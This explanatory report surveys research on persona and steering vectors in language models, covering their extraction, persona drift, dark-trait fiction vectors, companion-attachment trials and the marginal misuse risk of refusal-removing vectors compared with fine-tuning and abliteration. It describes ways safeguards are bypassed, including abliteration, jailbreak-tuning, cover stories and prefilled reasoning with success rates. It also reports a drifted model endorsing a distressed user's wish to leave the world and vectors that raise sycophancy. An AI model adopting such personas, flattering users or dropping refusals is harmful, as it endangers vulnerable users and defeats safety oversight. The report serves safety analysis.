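Runjin Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic and several other institutions, introduced persona vectors in 2025. Their method, which DeepLearning.AI describes in *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, needs only a trait's name and a short description. Claude 3.7 Sonnet uses these to write pairs of opposing system prompts, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI", and 40 neutral questions, such as how to treat animals. The target model answers under both kinds of prompt, ten times per question. The persona vector is the average hidden state for replies that show the trait minus the average for replies that don't.

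The study extracted vectors for three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts) in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a trait's vector while the models generated replies strengthened that trait. Subtracting it weakened the trait but also lowered the models' MMLU scores.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) reran the test on the same two models and a smaller Llama. A separate model scored each reply for the trait and for coherence. They compared methods at steering strengths where steered replies were as coherent as prompted ones. The table shows the average trait score out of 100.

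| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector at one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector at one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vectors at every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The mean-difference vectors, made with the original study's code, did far worse than a prompt. They scored higher (46.1, 49.8 and 74.8) when Heyman and Vandeputte let coherence fall to 80 out of 100. One reason for the gap may be that a prompt affects some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, while a fixed vector pushes every token equally.

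The vectors were trained to reproduce the hidden states that a prompt creates. A vector at every layer had roughly the same effect as the prompt. A llama.cpp file could hold these vectors, so a small download could install a strong persona.

### The assistant axis

A chatbot's usual helpful manner is a persona too. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared it with other characters a model can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, and averaged the hidden states for each role. The main direction of variation among these averages was much the same in all three models. Roles such as consultant and reviewer were at one end, close to the default assistant, and roles such as bard and ghost were at the other. Lu and colleagues then defined the assistant axis as the average hidden state of the default assistant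 minus the average across the roles.

Steering models away from the assistant persona made them more likely to adopt other personas. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally identified itself as Qwen, a language model. Steering made it introduce itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience, and stronger steering made it claim to pray to "the god of the code".

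Models also move along this axis without steering. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another AI model playing the user. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted the next reply's position on the axis well, but its distance from the previous reply poorly. So drift may depend less on the length of a conversation than on what the user keeps asking.

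Replies further from the assistant end were more often harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which acts only when the hidden state falls below a threshold t on the axis. If v is the axis with length one, then

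h' = h − min(h · v − t, 0) v

If t is 3, a hidden state at 1 gives min(1 − 3, 0) = −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves the state up to 3. A hidden state at 5 gives 0 and doesn't move. A llama.cpp control vector can't apply this cap. On prompts that use a persona to obtain harmful answers, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall performance on four ability tests. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using the same tests, so the method may work less well on new ones.

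### Vectors made for fictional villains

jukofyork's code includes prompts for four pairs of dark and benign traits: sadism and compassion, sociopathy and empathy, Machiavellianism and honesty, and narcissism and humility. The prompts don't tell the model to be cruel. They tell it to be an author, for example one whose characters find "fulfillment in inflicting suffering on others". The Hugging Face page for the collection *Creative Writing Control Vectors* advertises it with the line "So you like happy endings? Look elsewhere!!!"

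The finished vector may not separate the author from the character, even though the prompts do. llama.cpp adds it to the hidden state at every token, whether the model is writing a villain's speech or replying to someone who has just lost a job. Samples of fiction don't show how much cruelty gets into that reply.

A vector about characters might also affect the model's own manner. Vogel saw a similar spillover with her honesty vector, which she made from prompts about the model's own honesty but which also changed what the model said about another person's. A strong vector can also override the user's request. With a nihilism vector that gghfez describes as turned up "too high", Gemma 3 answered a request for an uplifting story with one about a weary diner worker under a "perfect, depressing grey" sky.

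A vector meant to install a cruel persona might instead represent cruelty mainly as a subject for stories. The steered chatbot would then write grim fiction but still treat the user kindly. The vector's maker could test for this by asking the model for advice on grief, debt or a quarrel, with and without the vector.

A file like the sadism vector is hard to classify by its name or purpose. A novelist and someone building an abusive chatbot could both use it, and at a negative strength it pushes the model towards compassion.

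### Possible harms

The strongest evidence on manipulative companions comes from a laboratory vector tested on people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues trained a vector for Llama-3.1-70B. At positive strengths, the model expressed emotion, claimed lived experiences and tried to build a relationship with the user, while at negative strengths it was cold and formal. In one randomised trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single session.

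In the four-week trial, people who talked to the warm versions were sadder when their conversations ended than those who talked to the cold ones, by about 6 points out of 100. They were also about 6 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person would come to want the AI more while liking it less. Attachment was greatest at a moderate strength of 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off.

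These figures compare a warm model with a cold one, so they don't show how much worse the warm model is than an ordinary chatbot. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already about as warm as Llama at a steering strength of 0.28. They mention lawsuits that followed the deaths of young chatbot users, but don't connect those cases with steering vectors.

The evidence that vectors could be used for political persuasion is indirect. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found directions for political stance, so a vector could probably shift a model's slant. People who rely on an AI companion might then be more willing to accept its views. Half of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trials discussed British policy with a model that argued for one side, but the main results concern attachment, wellbeing and beliefs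 about AI, not political opinions.

A single vector may also be too crude to create a convincing political character. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes a system that compresses a backstory of about 200 tokens into one list of numbers. The system kept a character's broad political orientation but tended to lose details, such as a strong conservative's liberal views on particular issues. This system works differently from llama.cpp, so the comparison is loose. Someone spreading propaganda might not need the details, or could put them in the prompt.

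Laboratory results suggest that vectors are poor tools for impersonation. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025; another version of *What Can We Actually Steer?*) compared prompts with mean-difference vectors on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how strongly the replies expressed the target, out of 100.

| Target | Prompt | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 87.9 | 90.8 |
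| Misaligned traits, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change how a model speaks but can't supply the facts of someone's life. A prompt that names Marie Curie draws on what the model already knows about her. Someone who wants a model to impersonate a person would therefore do better with a prompt, perhaps adding a vector for tone. Vectors had a small lead on personality and misaligned traits, but steered replies were less relevant to the question, scoring 44.0 for relevance across all the tests, compared with about 80 for prompted ones.

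Experiments show that persona vectors can make a model express hostility. The replies used to make the "evil" vector included "They should suffer and die", in answer to the question about animals. Whether such text would move a reader towards violence is still a matter of argument. Hunter's fear about abliterated models praising a bomb plan applies equally to a model with a sadistic or flattering persona.

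Lu and colleagues provide the closest example involving self-harm. In a single conversation with an AI playing a user in distress, Llama drifted away from the assistant persona and endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With activation capping, it recognised the distress and suggested that the user also seek contact with other people. Nobody had steered the original model towards harm, so the example shows that dangerous encouragement can accompany a change of persona, but not that shared vectors have caused any.

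### What a vector adds to a character card

People can also give a local model a persona with a system prompt or a character card, which is a text file describing a character that a chat program adds to the prompt. Both take almost no effort and work well at first. A vector might be useful to someone who wants the persona to last or to withstand the user's objections.

Personas set by prompts tend to fade. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Li and others in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds. The suspected cause is the model's declining attention to the original prompt as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) lists several later studies that also found a decline.

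A vector acts on every new token, so its effect might last longer than a prompt's. *DIAL* (2026) tests this with ten requests in one conversation. When the prompt named the concept only in the first turn, its effect had almost vanished by the tenth. Steering every token preserved the concept better than either this prompt or one that repeated the concept in every turn. But steering also worked less well than it did when the same requests were asked separately. *DIAL* uses a trained steering method, so a hobbyist's vector might fade faster.

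Vectors also tend to be harder for a user to override than prompt instructions. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) explains that an instruction in the prompt competes with other text, whereas a user's message can't directly change a vector added to the hidden state. The message still affects the hidden state indirectly, so the protection isn't complete.

Kirk and colleagues tested this by having simulated users ask for a different manner halfway through a conversation, for example by telling a friendly model to act more like a tool. With the vector at a strength of 1.5 in either direction, the model's behaviour shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were given personas by prompt, shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points. Llama without the vector shifted similarly, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference. The trials with real people used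 strengths of no more than 1, which may be easier to override.

Maiya and colleagues found that this resistance depends on the model. They gave three models 11 personas, told them in eight different ways to drop the persona, and checked whether a classifier could still recognise it. Prompted personas often reverted to the usual assistant. Steered personas were much more robust on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, but did poorly on Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering could also exaggerate a trait. When asked about vaccines, Llama with a sarcastic persona wrote that they were "A SCIENTIFIC MASTERPIECE OF GENIUS".

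The other difference is that people can read a character card. If a companion's card includes an instruction to make the user feel guilty for leaving, anyone who opens the file can see it. A vector with the same effect is a list of numbers, and its name may describe only part of what it does. Kirk and colleagues' relationship vector also raised the model's sycophancy score, from 36.9 per cent at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at 1.5. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a vector for a conscientious, agreeable persona weakened one Llama model's refusals.

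### Fiction, less flattery and monitoring

A novelist may need a villain who stays cruel for a whole chapter, or a bleak ending. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that steering can help a model stay in a role instead of reminding the reader that it is an AI, though too much steering can make its prose mystical. Other users want livelier models. *i gave llms emotional damage*, a LessWrong post, sets out a plan to steer models by emotions such as anger and joy because they have become too "boring, corporate, and sane". More such vectors will probably become available, since *PERSONA* (2026), a paper on combining personality traits, includes a promise to release its vectors.

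Vectors can also make a model less flattering. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, participants at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. They rated both about equally helpful throughout, so someone who wants straightforward advice may lose little by choosing a colder model. At steering strengths between −1 and 1, most ability scores stayed within 2 to 5 per cent of the unsteered model's.

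Runjin Chen's team found that subtracting a persona vector from a finished model made it less capable. Developers can avoid this loss by using the vector during fine-tuning instead. The team added the unwanted trait's vector while training the model. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training changed the parameters less to produce it. When the team removed the vector afterwards, the model showed less of the trait, and its MMLU score didn't fall.

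Monitoring leaves the model's replies unchanged. The software measures how closely the hidden state matches a persona vector and warns someone if the match is too strong. Runjin Chen's team found that this match, measured just before a reply began, predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait. They also used the vectors to check eight training datasets before fine-tuning. The further a dataset's answers lay beyond the model's own along a trait's vector, the more the trait strengthened after fine-tuning on that dataset.

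Persona directions seem better at detecting traits than at changing them. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports that Frising and Balcells found this for the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. Juan Cadile found much the same for empathy. Detection worked very well, but the results of steering depended on the model. Qwen stayed coherent whether he added or removed empathy, while Dolphin, an uncensored model, became incoherent when he removed it.

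A monitor can still miss a trait that takes several forms. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that persona vectors helped detect sycophancy and deception across different sets of examples in two small Llama models. But the examples of sycophancy fell into two distinct groups, and a detector trained on one group worked poorly on the other.

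## Vectors and fine-tuning compared as routes to misuse

Someone who wants a local model to answer harmful requests can already fine-tune it or download a copy that another person has modified. The marginal risk of a shared steering vector is the harm it adds beyond what these options make possible, so it depends on what the vector's users would have done without it. If 400 people use a refusal-removing vector and 350 of them would otherwise have downloaded an abliterated model, the vector has given an unrestricted model to only 50 additional people.

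The argument that shared vectors add little risk has three premises:

1. Fine-tuning and ready-made abliterated models already remove refusals.
2. They do so at least as well as vectors.
3. They are easy enough to obtain that few people who want an unrestricted model go without one.

If all three are true, the marginal risk of vectors is small.

### Fine-tuning already removes refusals

Fine-tuning has removed refusals cheaply for years. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* describes two early results. One team used LoRA to remove most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200 with 2024 technology. Another used 100 hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had previously refused.

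Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a determined attacker could make the larger of its two versions. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained the model further with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely, and gave high scores to answers that complied with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

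Developers have tried to make safety training harder to undo, so far with little success. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Eight of the nine are forms of fine-tuning, and two of those use harmless data, because even ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals.

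For each model and attack, Hossain and colleagues ran an automatic search over 40 settings and picked the one that made the model most harmful without cutting its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores a reply from 0 to 1 based on how fully it complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing the reply is. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on examples with a jailbreak built in, was usually the most severe.

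Papers that introduce defences often report that the defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment to the parameters. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them. One of the hardened Llama models had been trained against simulated removal of its refusal direction, but it also scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. A developer who found a way to block refusal vectors would still have to defend against fine-tuning.

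### Whether vectors do it any better

*TamperBench* doesn't compare vectors with fine-tuning, because its suite of attacks includes no steering vectors. The only attack in the suite that isn't fine-tuning alters embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens.

Using a steering vector to remove a direction everywhere in a model is equivalent, apart from rounding, to abliterating the model with the same direction, so there is little need to compare the two by experiment. Vectors that are added, or that act in only some places, could do better or worse than an abliterated model.

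Results for the other routes come from different models and different requests, so they can be compared only roughly. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied a large open-weight model from Z.ai in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that they abliterated GLM-5.3 and cut its refusals of clearly harmful requests from more than 90 per cent to between 2 and 12 per cent, with no loss on science questions. That leaves a few more refusals than Wallace and colleagues' training left in gpt-oss. In both cases, few refusals remain for a vector to remove.

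A proper test would apply every method to the same model, search for each method's best setting and limit how much ability the model can lose, as Hossain and colleagues did. When they removed this limit, some models scored as very harmful after losing much of the ability that would make their answers useful to an attacker. A vector applied too strongly could look dangerous for the same reason.

### What each route costs

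The table compares the three routes for someone who wants an unrestricted model. "No data" marks a point that none of these studies measured.

| | Downloading a vector | Downloading an abliterated model | Fine-tuning a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | None for the user | None for the user | About 100 examples for Llama 2 |
| Computing cost | None for the user; no data on the maker's cost for refusal vectors | None for the user; $1,200 to $4,400 for the maker with GLM-5.3 | Under $200 for a 70-billion-parameter model |
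| Skill | Finding a compatible program and setting the strength | Running an ordinary model | Preparing examples and running training software |
| Time | Seconds, if the user has the model | Hours for a large model | About an hour for Llama 2, plus preparation |
| Download size | 0.7 megabytes for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plus the model | About 87 gigabytes for a model of that size | The original model |
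| Reliability | No data from a side-by-side test | 2 to 12 per cent of refusals left in GLM-5.3 | Nearly no refusals left in gpt-oss |
| New knowledge | None expected; no data from a direct test | None expected | Possible |
| Reversibility | Unload the file | Return to the original | Unload the adapter or return to the original |
| Visibility to a host | The upload and the number of downloads | The upload and the number of downloads | Nothing, unless someone uploads the result |

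The costs in the table don't show whether fine-tuning is cheaper than abliteration, because GLM-5.3 is a much newer model that needs data-centre hardware. Fasano and colleagues used about 2,200 GPU hours on it, at a cost of $4,400. They estimate that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, which is where the lower figure comes from. A refusal vector for GLM-5.3 might cost a similar amount, since its maker would still have to run the model and search for a direction that works.

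Only one person has to modify a model before everyone else can download the result. According to Vonk, modified copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. Thousands of abliterated models are already available, so the third premise seems safe for any popular model. It is weaker for an obscure or very new model that nobody has modified yet, or one whose only modified copies are poor.

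Running an uncensored model can be harder than getting one. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one among the 529 models available through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hosted models. Most people who want one therefore have to run it themselves or rent a machine. A vector doesn't help with this, because the model it steers still needs the same hardware.

Whichever route someone takes, the host learns little about what happens after the download. Copies that third parties upload to Hugging Face don't always require the login that the original developer asks for, so people can download them without giving a name. If someone fine-tunes a model at home and never shares it, the host can see only that they downloaded the original.

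### Which route offenders choose

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for uncensored models on Hugging Face and for the services that criminals and others had built on them. Many models there have incomplete descriptions, so the researchers built a graph linking each model to the models and datasets it came from, then trained a classifier to infer from those links which models lacked safeguards. The classifier identified 11,598 such models in data collected up to July 2025.

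The team found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models through seven directories of AI tools, and another 229 applications by searching GitHub. The applications offered services such as erotic role-play, uncensored chat, and help with hacking and malicious code. Three underground forums had 32 listings related to uncensored models. Experienced users on these forums posted instructions and scripts for building cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots sold to criminals.

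People had made the models by fine-tuning, abliteration, merging several models or compressing an already uncensored model. Steering vectors don't appear among these methods, but the search covered only complete language models, so it couldn't have found any. The study therefore shows that offenders use ready-made models, but not that they avoid vectors.

Some of the models never had refusals to remove. WormGPT reportedly ran on GPT-J, one of the earliest models in the collection. The most downloaded model, with nearly 20 million downloads, was the original Mistral-7B, which Lin and colleagues count as uncensored because it came without moderation. Most of those downloads presumably had nothing to do with crime, so download totals are a poor guide to the number of offenders.

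Vectors are also less useful to these services because the operator of a role-play site chooses one model for all its customers, who never handle a file. One such site reportedly has more than 14,000 active users, many of whom pay $19.99 a month. An operator with that income can easily afford a large download.

Hackers have more recently discussed prompts, which need no modified file. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint said that users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). This is one consultant's account of what people say, which may differ from what they do, but it fits the evidence from Lin and colleagues that offenders use whatever is already available.

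### What fine-tuning can add and a vector can't

An attacker might want to give a model new skills as well as remove its refusals. Fine-tuning can do both, but a steering vector can only change how the model uses the skills it already has.

Suppose a model can't answer two chemistry questions. At some layer, the first question gives a hidden state of (1, 0) and the second gives (0, 1). To produce the right answers, the layer would have to add (3, 0) for the first and (0, 3) for the second. Fine-tuning can change the weights so that each question gets its own addition. A steering vector of (3, 0) would be added for both questions, so it would help with the first and mislead the model on the second. Projection removal supplies no new information either, because it only deletes part of the hidden state.

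The difference between redirecting and teaching is less clear in practice. For example, the maths-trained vectors in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* improved base models' scores. The base models could presumably already do much of the reasoning but often didn't. A vector might bring out a dangerous skill in the same way if the model had learned it but rarely showed it.

GLM-5.3's hacking ability is a good example of a skill that came from training. Xu's *China's Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models* reports that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that its gains came from further training. Z.ai let it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In one of Anthropic's tests, which has 100 tasks, the model must exploit a flaw to take control of an open-source program. GLM-5.2 scored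 zero and GLM-5.3 scored 4 per cent.

A refusal vector probably couldn't have closed that gap, because GLM-5.2 was limited by its ability rather than by refusals. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that the model's safeguards already allowed it to help develop exploits, which are programs or methods that take advantage of a flaw.

But Z.ai is a large developer, and an attacker may not be able to match its training. Wallace and colleagues tested what an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars could do with gpt-oss. To improve the model's hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. In five simulated networks,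 it completed no attack without hints.

In biology, the model improved much more. One test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it stayed below the company's "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

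Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to the removal of refusals and to web browsing. The fact that vectors can't teach a model new skills is therefore less reassuring, because a vector might also remove the refusals and the released model could already browse, though the extra training made it better at browsing. In the hacking tests, however, gpt-oss never refused, so a vector that removes refusals would not have helped an attacker. How much a vector adds therefore depends on whether refusals or missing skills limit the model, which can differ between subjects in the same model.

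### When the knowledge is missing

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model's ignorance of a dangerous subject survives an attack. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter used a list of technical terms and removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training.

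The filtered models did poorly on proxy questions for dangerous biological knowledge, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the subject removed from their training data. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. If that much relevant text doesn't easily restore the knowledge, adding one fixed vector per layer is very unlikely to.

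The same result shows that fine-tuning doesn't quickly teach a model a new field. Jain and others wrote in 2023 that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities" and usually adds a thin layer on top of what the model can already do. O'Brien and colleagues quote this passage at the start of their paper. If Jain and others are right, cheap fine-tuning and vectors are more alike than the chemistry example suggests, and the full difference appears only with long or expensive training.

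Wallace and colleagues found less benefit from limiting training data than O'Brien and colleagues did. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on biology. However, halving a dataset may leave most of its facts in place, because many documents repeat them. O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that their filter caught. Their evidence is also stronger because they compared models that differed only in training data, although those models were much smaller.

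O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. No defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with this kind of retrieval. A vector can't restore the filtered knowledge, but it could make a model willing to work with documents that someone else supplies, so the knowledge available for misuse includes whatever the user gives the model to read.

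### The model sets the stakes

The same refusal vector would matter far more on a strong model than on a weak one. Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 mainly on ExploitBench, in which a model must build a complete exploit for a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12 per cent. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56, or 14 per cent.

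In a separate session, a researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer.

Fasano and colleagues measured how easily an attacker could get round GLM-5.3's refusals in a simulated world, with 50 attempts for each variant of a method. A cover story about a security exercise worked 64 per cent of the time. Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it worked 92 per cent of the time, and the abliterated version complied every time. A refusal vector for GLM-5.3 would therefore be an alternative to a cover story that already works in most attempts and needs no file.

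Vonk points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. But other evaluators also rate recent open-weight models as strong. Vonk reports that the US government assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and about four months behind the best American models. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

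There was little sign of real damage in the first weeks after Z.ai released the model's weights. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued this weakened the case for banning open models. By 6 October 2026, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. But that is a short time, and investigators would find it hard to identify a model that an attacker runs privately. Fasano and colleagues add that defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws.

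The marginal risk from vectors can therefore grow even if the number of extra users doesn't. In the example at the start of this section, the vector gave 50 more people an unrestricted model. They can do limited harm with an old model that writes clumsy scam emails, but much more with one that can build exploits.

### Whether small files widen access

The best reply to the marginal-risk argument is that vectors could bring an unrestricted model to more people even if they add no capability. For someone who already runs DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an abliterated copy would take up another 87 gigabytes of disk space and nearly two hours to download at 100 megabits per second. A 0.7-megabyte vector would download in less than a tenth of a second. The user could load it for one conversation, adjust its strength and go back to the normal model for everything else.

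Makers also benefit, because they don't have to train anything or upload a whole checkpoint, and they can send the file by email or chat. Some might therefore make vectors for models that nobody has bothered to abliterate.

These advantages are smaller for a newcomer, who has to download the 87-gigabyte model either way. To use a vector, a newcomer would also have to find one and a compatible program, so the abliterated model is usually easier for someone with little technical skill. Someone highly skilled can use any of the routes.

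The people a vector would newly reach are therefore mostly those who already run a large model and can change a setting, but wouldn't go to the trouble of finding or making a modified copy. This group is probably small for popular models and larger for big, recent ones. These sizes are guesses, because both large surveys of Hugging Face counted models, not vectors. Download figures for refusal vectors would help most for models with no abliterated version, since people who downloaded them had fewer alternatives.

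Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because each open-weight release could add only a little risk over the previous one while the risk eventually reaches a dangerous level. Shared files raise a similar problem. A host might allow a refusal vector because an abliterated copy of the model is already online, then allow the next abliterated copy because the vector is online. Each decision would look reasonable, and removing any one file would never seem worthwhile because the others would still be available.

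## What can be known about a vector from its file

Provenance, a checkable record of a file's origin and any later changes, can show who made a control vector and which model and prompts it came from. Only testing can show what the vector does to a user's own model, because a vector made for concise answers may also have effects that even its maker doesn't know about.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tested a conciseness vector on Qwen2.5-7B. The vector shortened the model's answers, as intended, but it also raised the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer from 24.5 to 32.5 per cent, averaged over seven ways of asking. A user could not have learned this even from a complete and honest record of how someone made the vector.

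### Ordinary traits that change refusals

In March 2026, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, reported a wider audit. It covered Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They made mean-difference vectors for nine traits with no explicit link to refusal:

- sycophancy
- openness
- corrigibility
- a tendency to make up facts
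- a preference for immediate rewards
- an instinct for survival
- awareness of being a language model
- willingness to coordinate with other AI systems
- opposition to LGBTQ rights

They then gave each model the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set, both as written and with two simple jailbreaks. Another model judged the replies. The attack success rate is the percentage of readable replies that were unsafe.

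On the plain requests, steering typically changed this rate by less than 15 percentage points. With a jailbreak added, the vectors for some traits often raised it by more than 30 points. The largest rise was 57 points and the largest fall was 50. A vector can therefore look fairly safe on plain requests and still make a weak jailbreak work.

These effects were hard to predict from the names of the traits. The vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised the rate, which makes sense because both make a model more agreeable. But the vectors for willingness to coordinate with other AI systems and opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered it. The second of these also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

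Using a vector at a negative strength roughly reversed its effect on safety. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) similarly warns that a direction that improves safety may reduce it when someone flips the sign. Since the user chooses the sign, the same file can make a model either safer or less safe.

Ability tests would not have revealed most of this. Scores on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, mostly changed by less than 5 points, although one vector raised Qwen 7B's MMLU score by 12.

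Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive, but their results are mixed. Under one jailbreak, the average change in the Qwen models was 1.4 points at 3 billion parameters, 13.5 at 7 billion, 20.6 at 14 billion and 12.7 at 32 billion. Under the other, the change grew with each increase in size, from 3.3 to 17.9 points.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

To find a cause, Li and colleagues compared each vector with the model's refusal direction. Vectors tended to raise the attack success rate if they pointed partly against that direction and lower it if they pointed partly along it. On plain requests, the correlation was between −0.78 and −0.96 in all six models, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Under one of the jailbreaks, the correlation vanished in the smallest model but stayed between −0.92 and −0.95 in the other five. Each correlation rests on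 only nine vectors, but the pattern is very consistent.

This overlap seems to account for only part of the problem. When Li and colleagues subtracted the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction and reran the tests, the average change in attack success shrank by 15 to 25 per cent in most of the models. For Qwen 14B under the jailbreak that affected it most, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

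They suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, so a vector can avoid the main one and still disturb the others. They also suggest that later layers may turn what remains of the vector back into a push against refusal.

The first explanation also shows how the amount of a direction in a vector can correlate strongly with the vector's effect, even though removing that direction undoes little of the effect. Suppose two directions weaken refusals equally per unit, and three vectors contain 1, 2 and 3 units of the first and 4, 8 and 12 units of the second. The amount of the first direction predicts each vector's total effect perfectly, but removing it takes away only a fifth of that effect.

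### Random and harmless-looking directions

Some vectors weaken refusals even though they barely overlap with the model's refusal direction. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered several families of models in random directions, which have no intended meaning. This raised the models' compliance with JailbreakBench's harmful requests from zero to between 1 and 13 per cent, depending on the model and the request.

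Another test used 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B. People often use such directions for steering because each comes with a readable label. On average, the model complied with 4.6 per cent of the requests, the same as with random directions. Of the 1,000 directions, 817 led it to comply with at least one request and 353 with at least five. Some of the most harmful directions had labels such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options".

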